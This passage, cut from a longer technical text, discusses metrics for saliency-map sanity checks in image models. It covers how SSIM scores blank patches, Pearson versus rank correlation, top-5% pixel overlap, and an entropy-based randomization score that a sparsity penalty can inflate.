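which looks like a pass although the maps highlight the same pixels. SSIM can err in the opposite direction. A patch that is blank in both maps has zero means and variances, so it scores 1. If 90% of the patches are blank in both maps, the average is about 0.9 even when the highlighted pixels don't overlap at all.

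Pearson correlation uses the scores instead of their ranks, so the top pixels have more influence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports both correlations for one interpretable image model and finds greater similarity with Pearson. Whether the scores keep their signs matters too. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation for integrated gradients on an Inception network fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized, much as Adebayo and colleagues found when they kept the signs. For sparse maps, a simpler measure would be the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map, which is 5% by chance.

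Hedström and colleagues also propose a version that needs no similarity measure. It compares the entropy $\xi$ of the values in the trained network's map $e$ with that of the map $\hat{e}$ after full randomization:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A higher score is considered better because a random network's map should contain less information and therefore look more disordered. The score is better suited to comparing attribution methods on one ordinary network than to comparing training schemes. Most values in a sparse map are nearly equal, so its entropy is low. If the random network's map has an entropy of 4 and the ordinary network's map has 3.5, the score is (4 − 3.5)/3.5 = 0.14. A penalty that lowers the trained map's entropy to 2 raises the score to (4 − 2)/2 = 1.0, even if the map depends no more closely on what the network learned about the classes.
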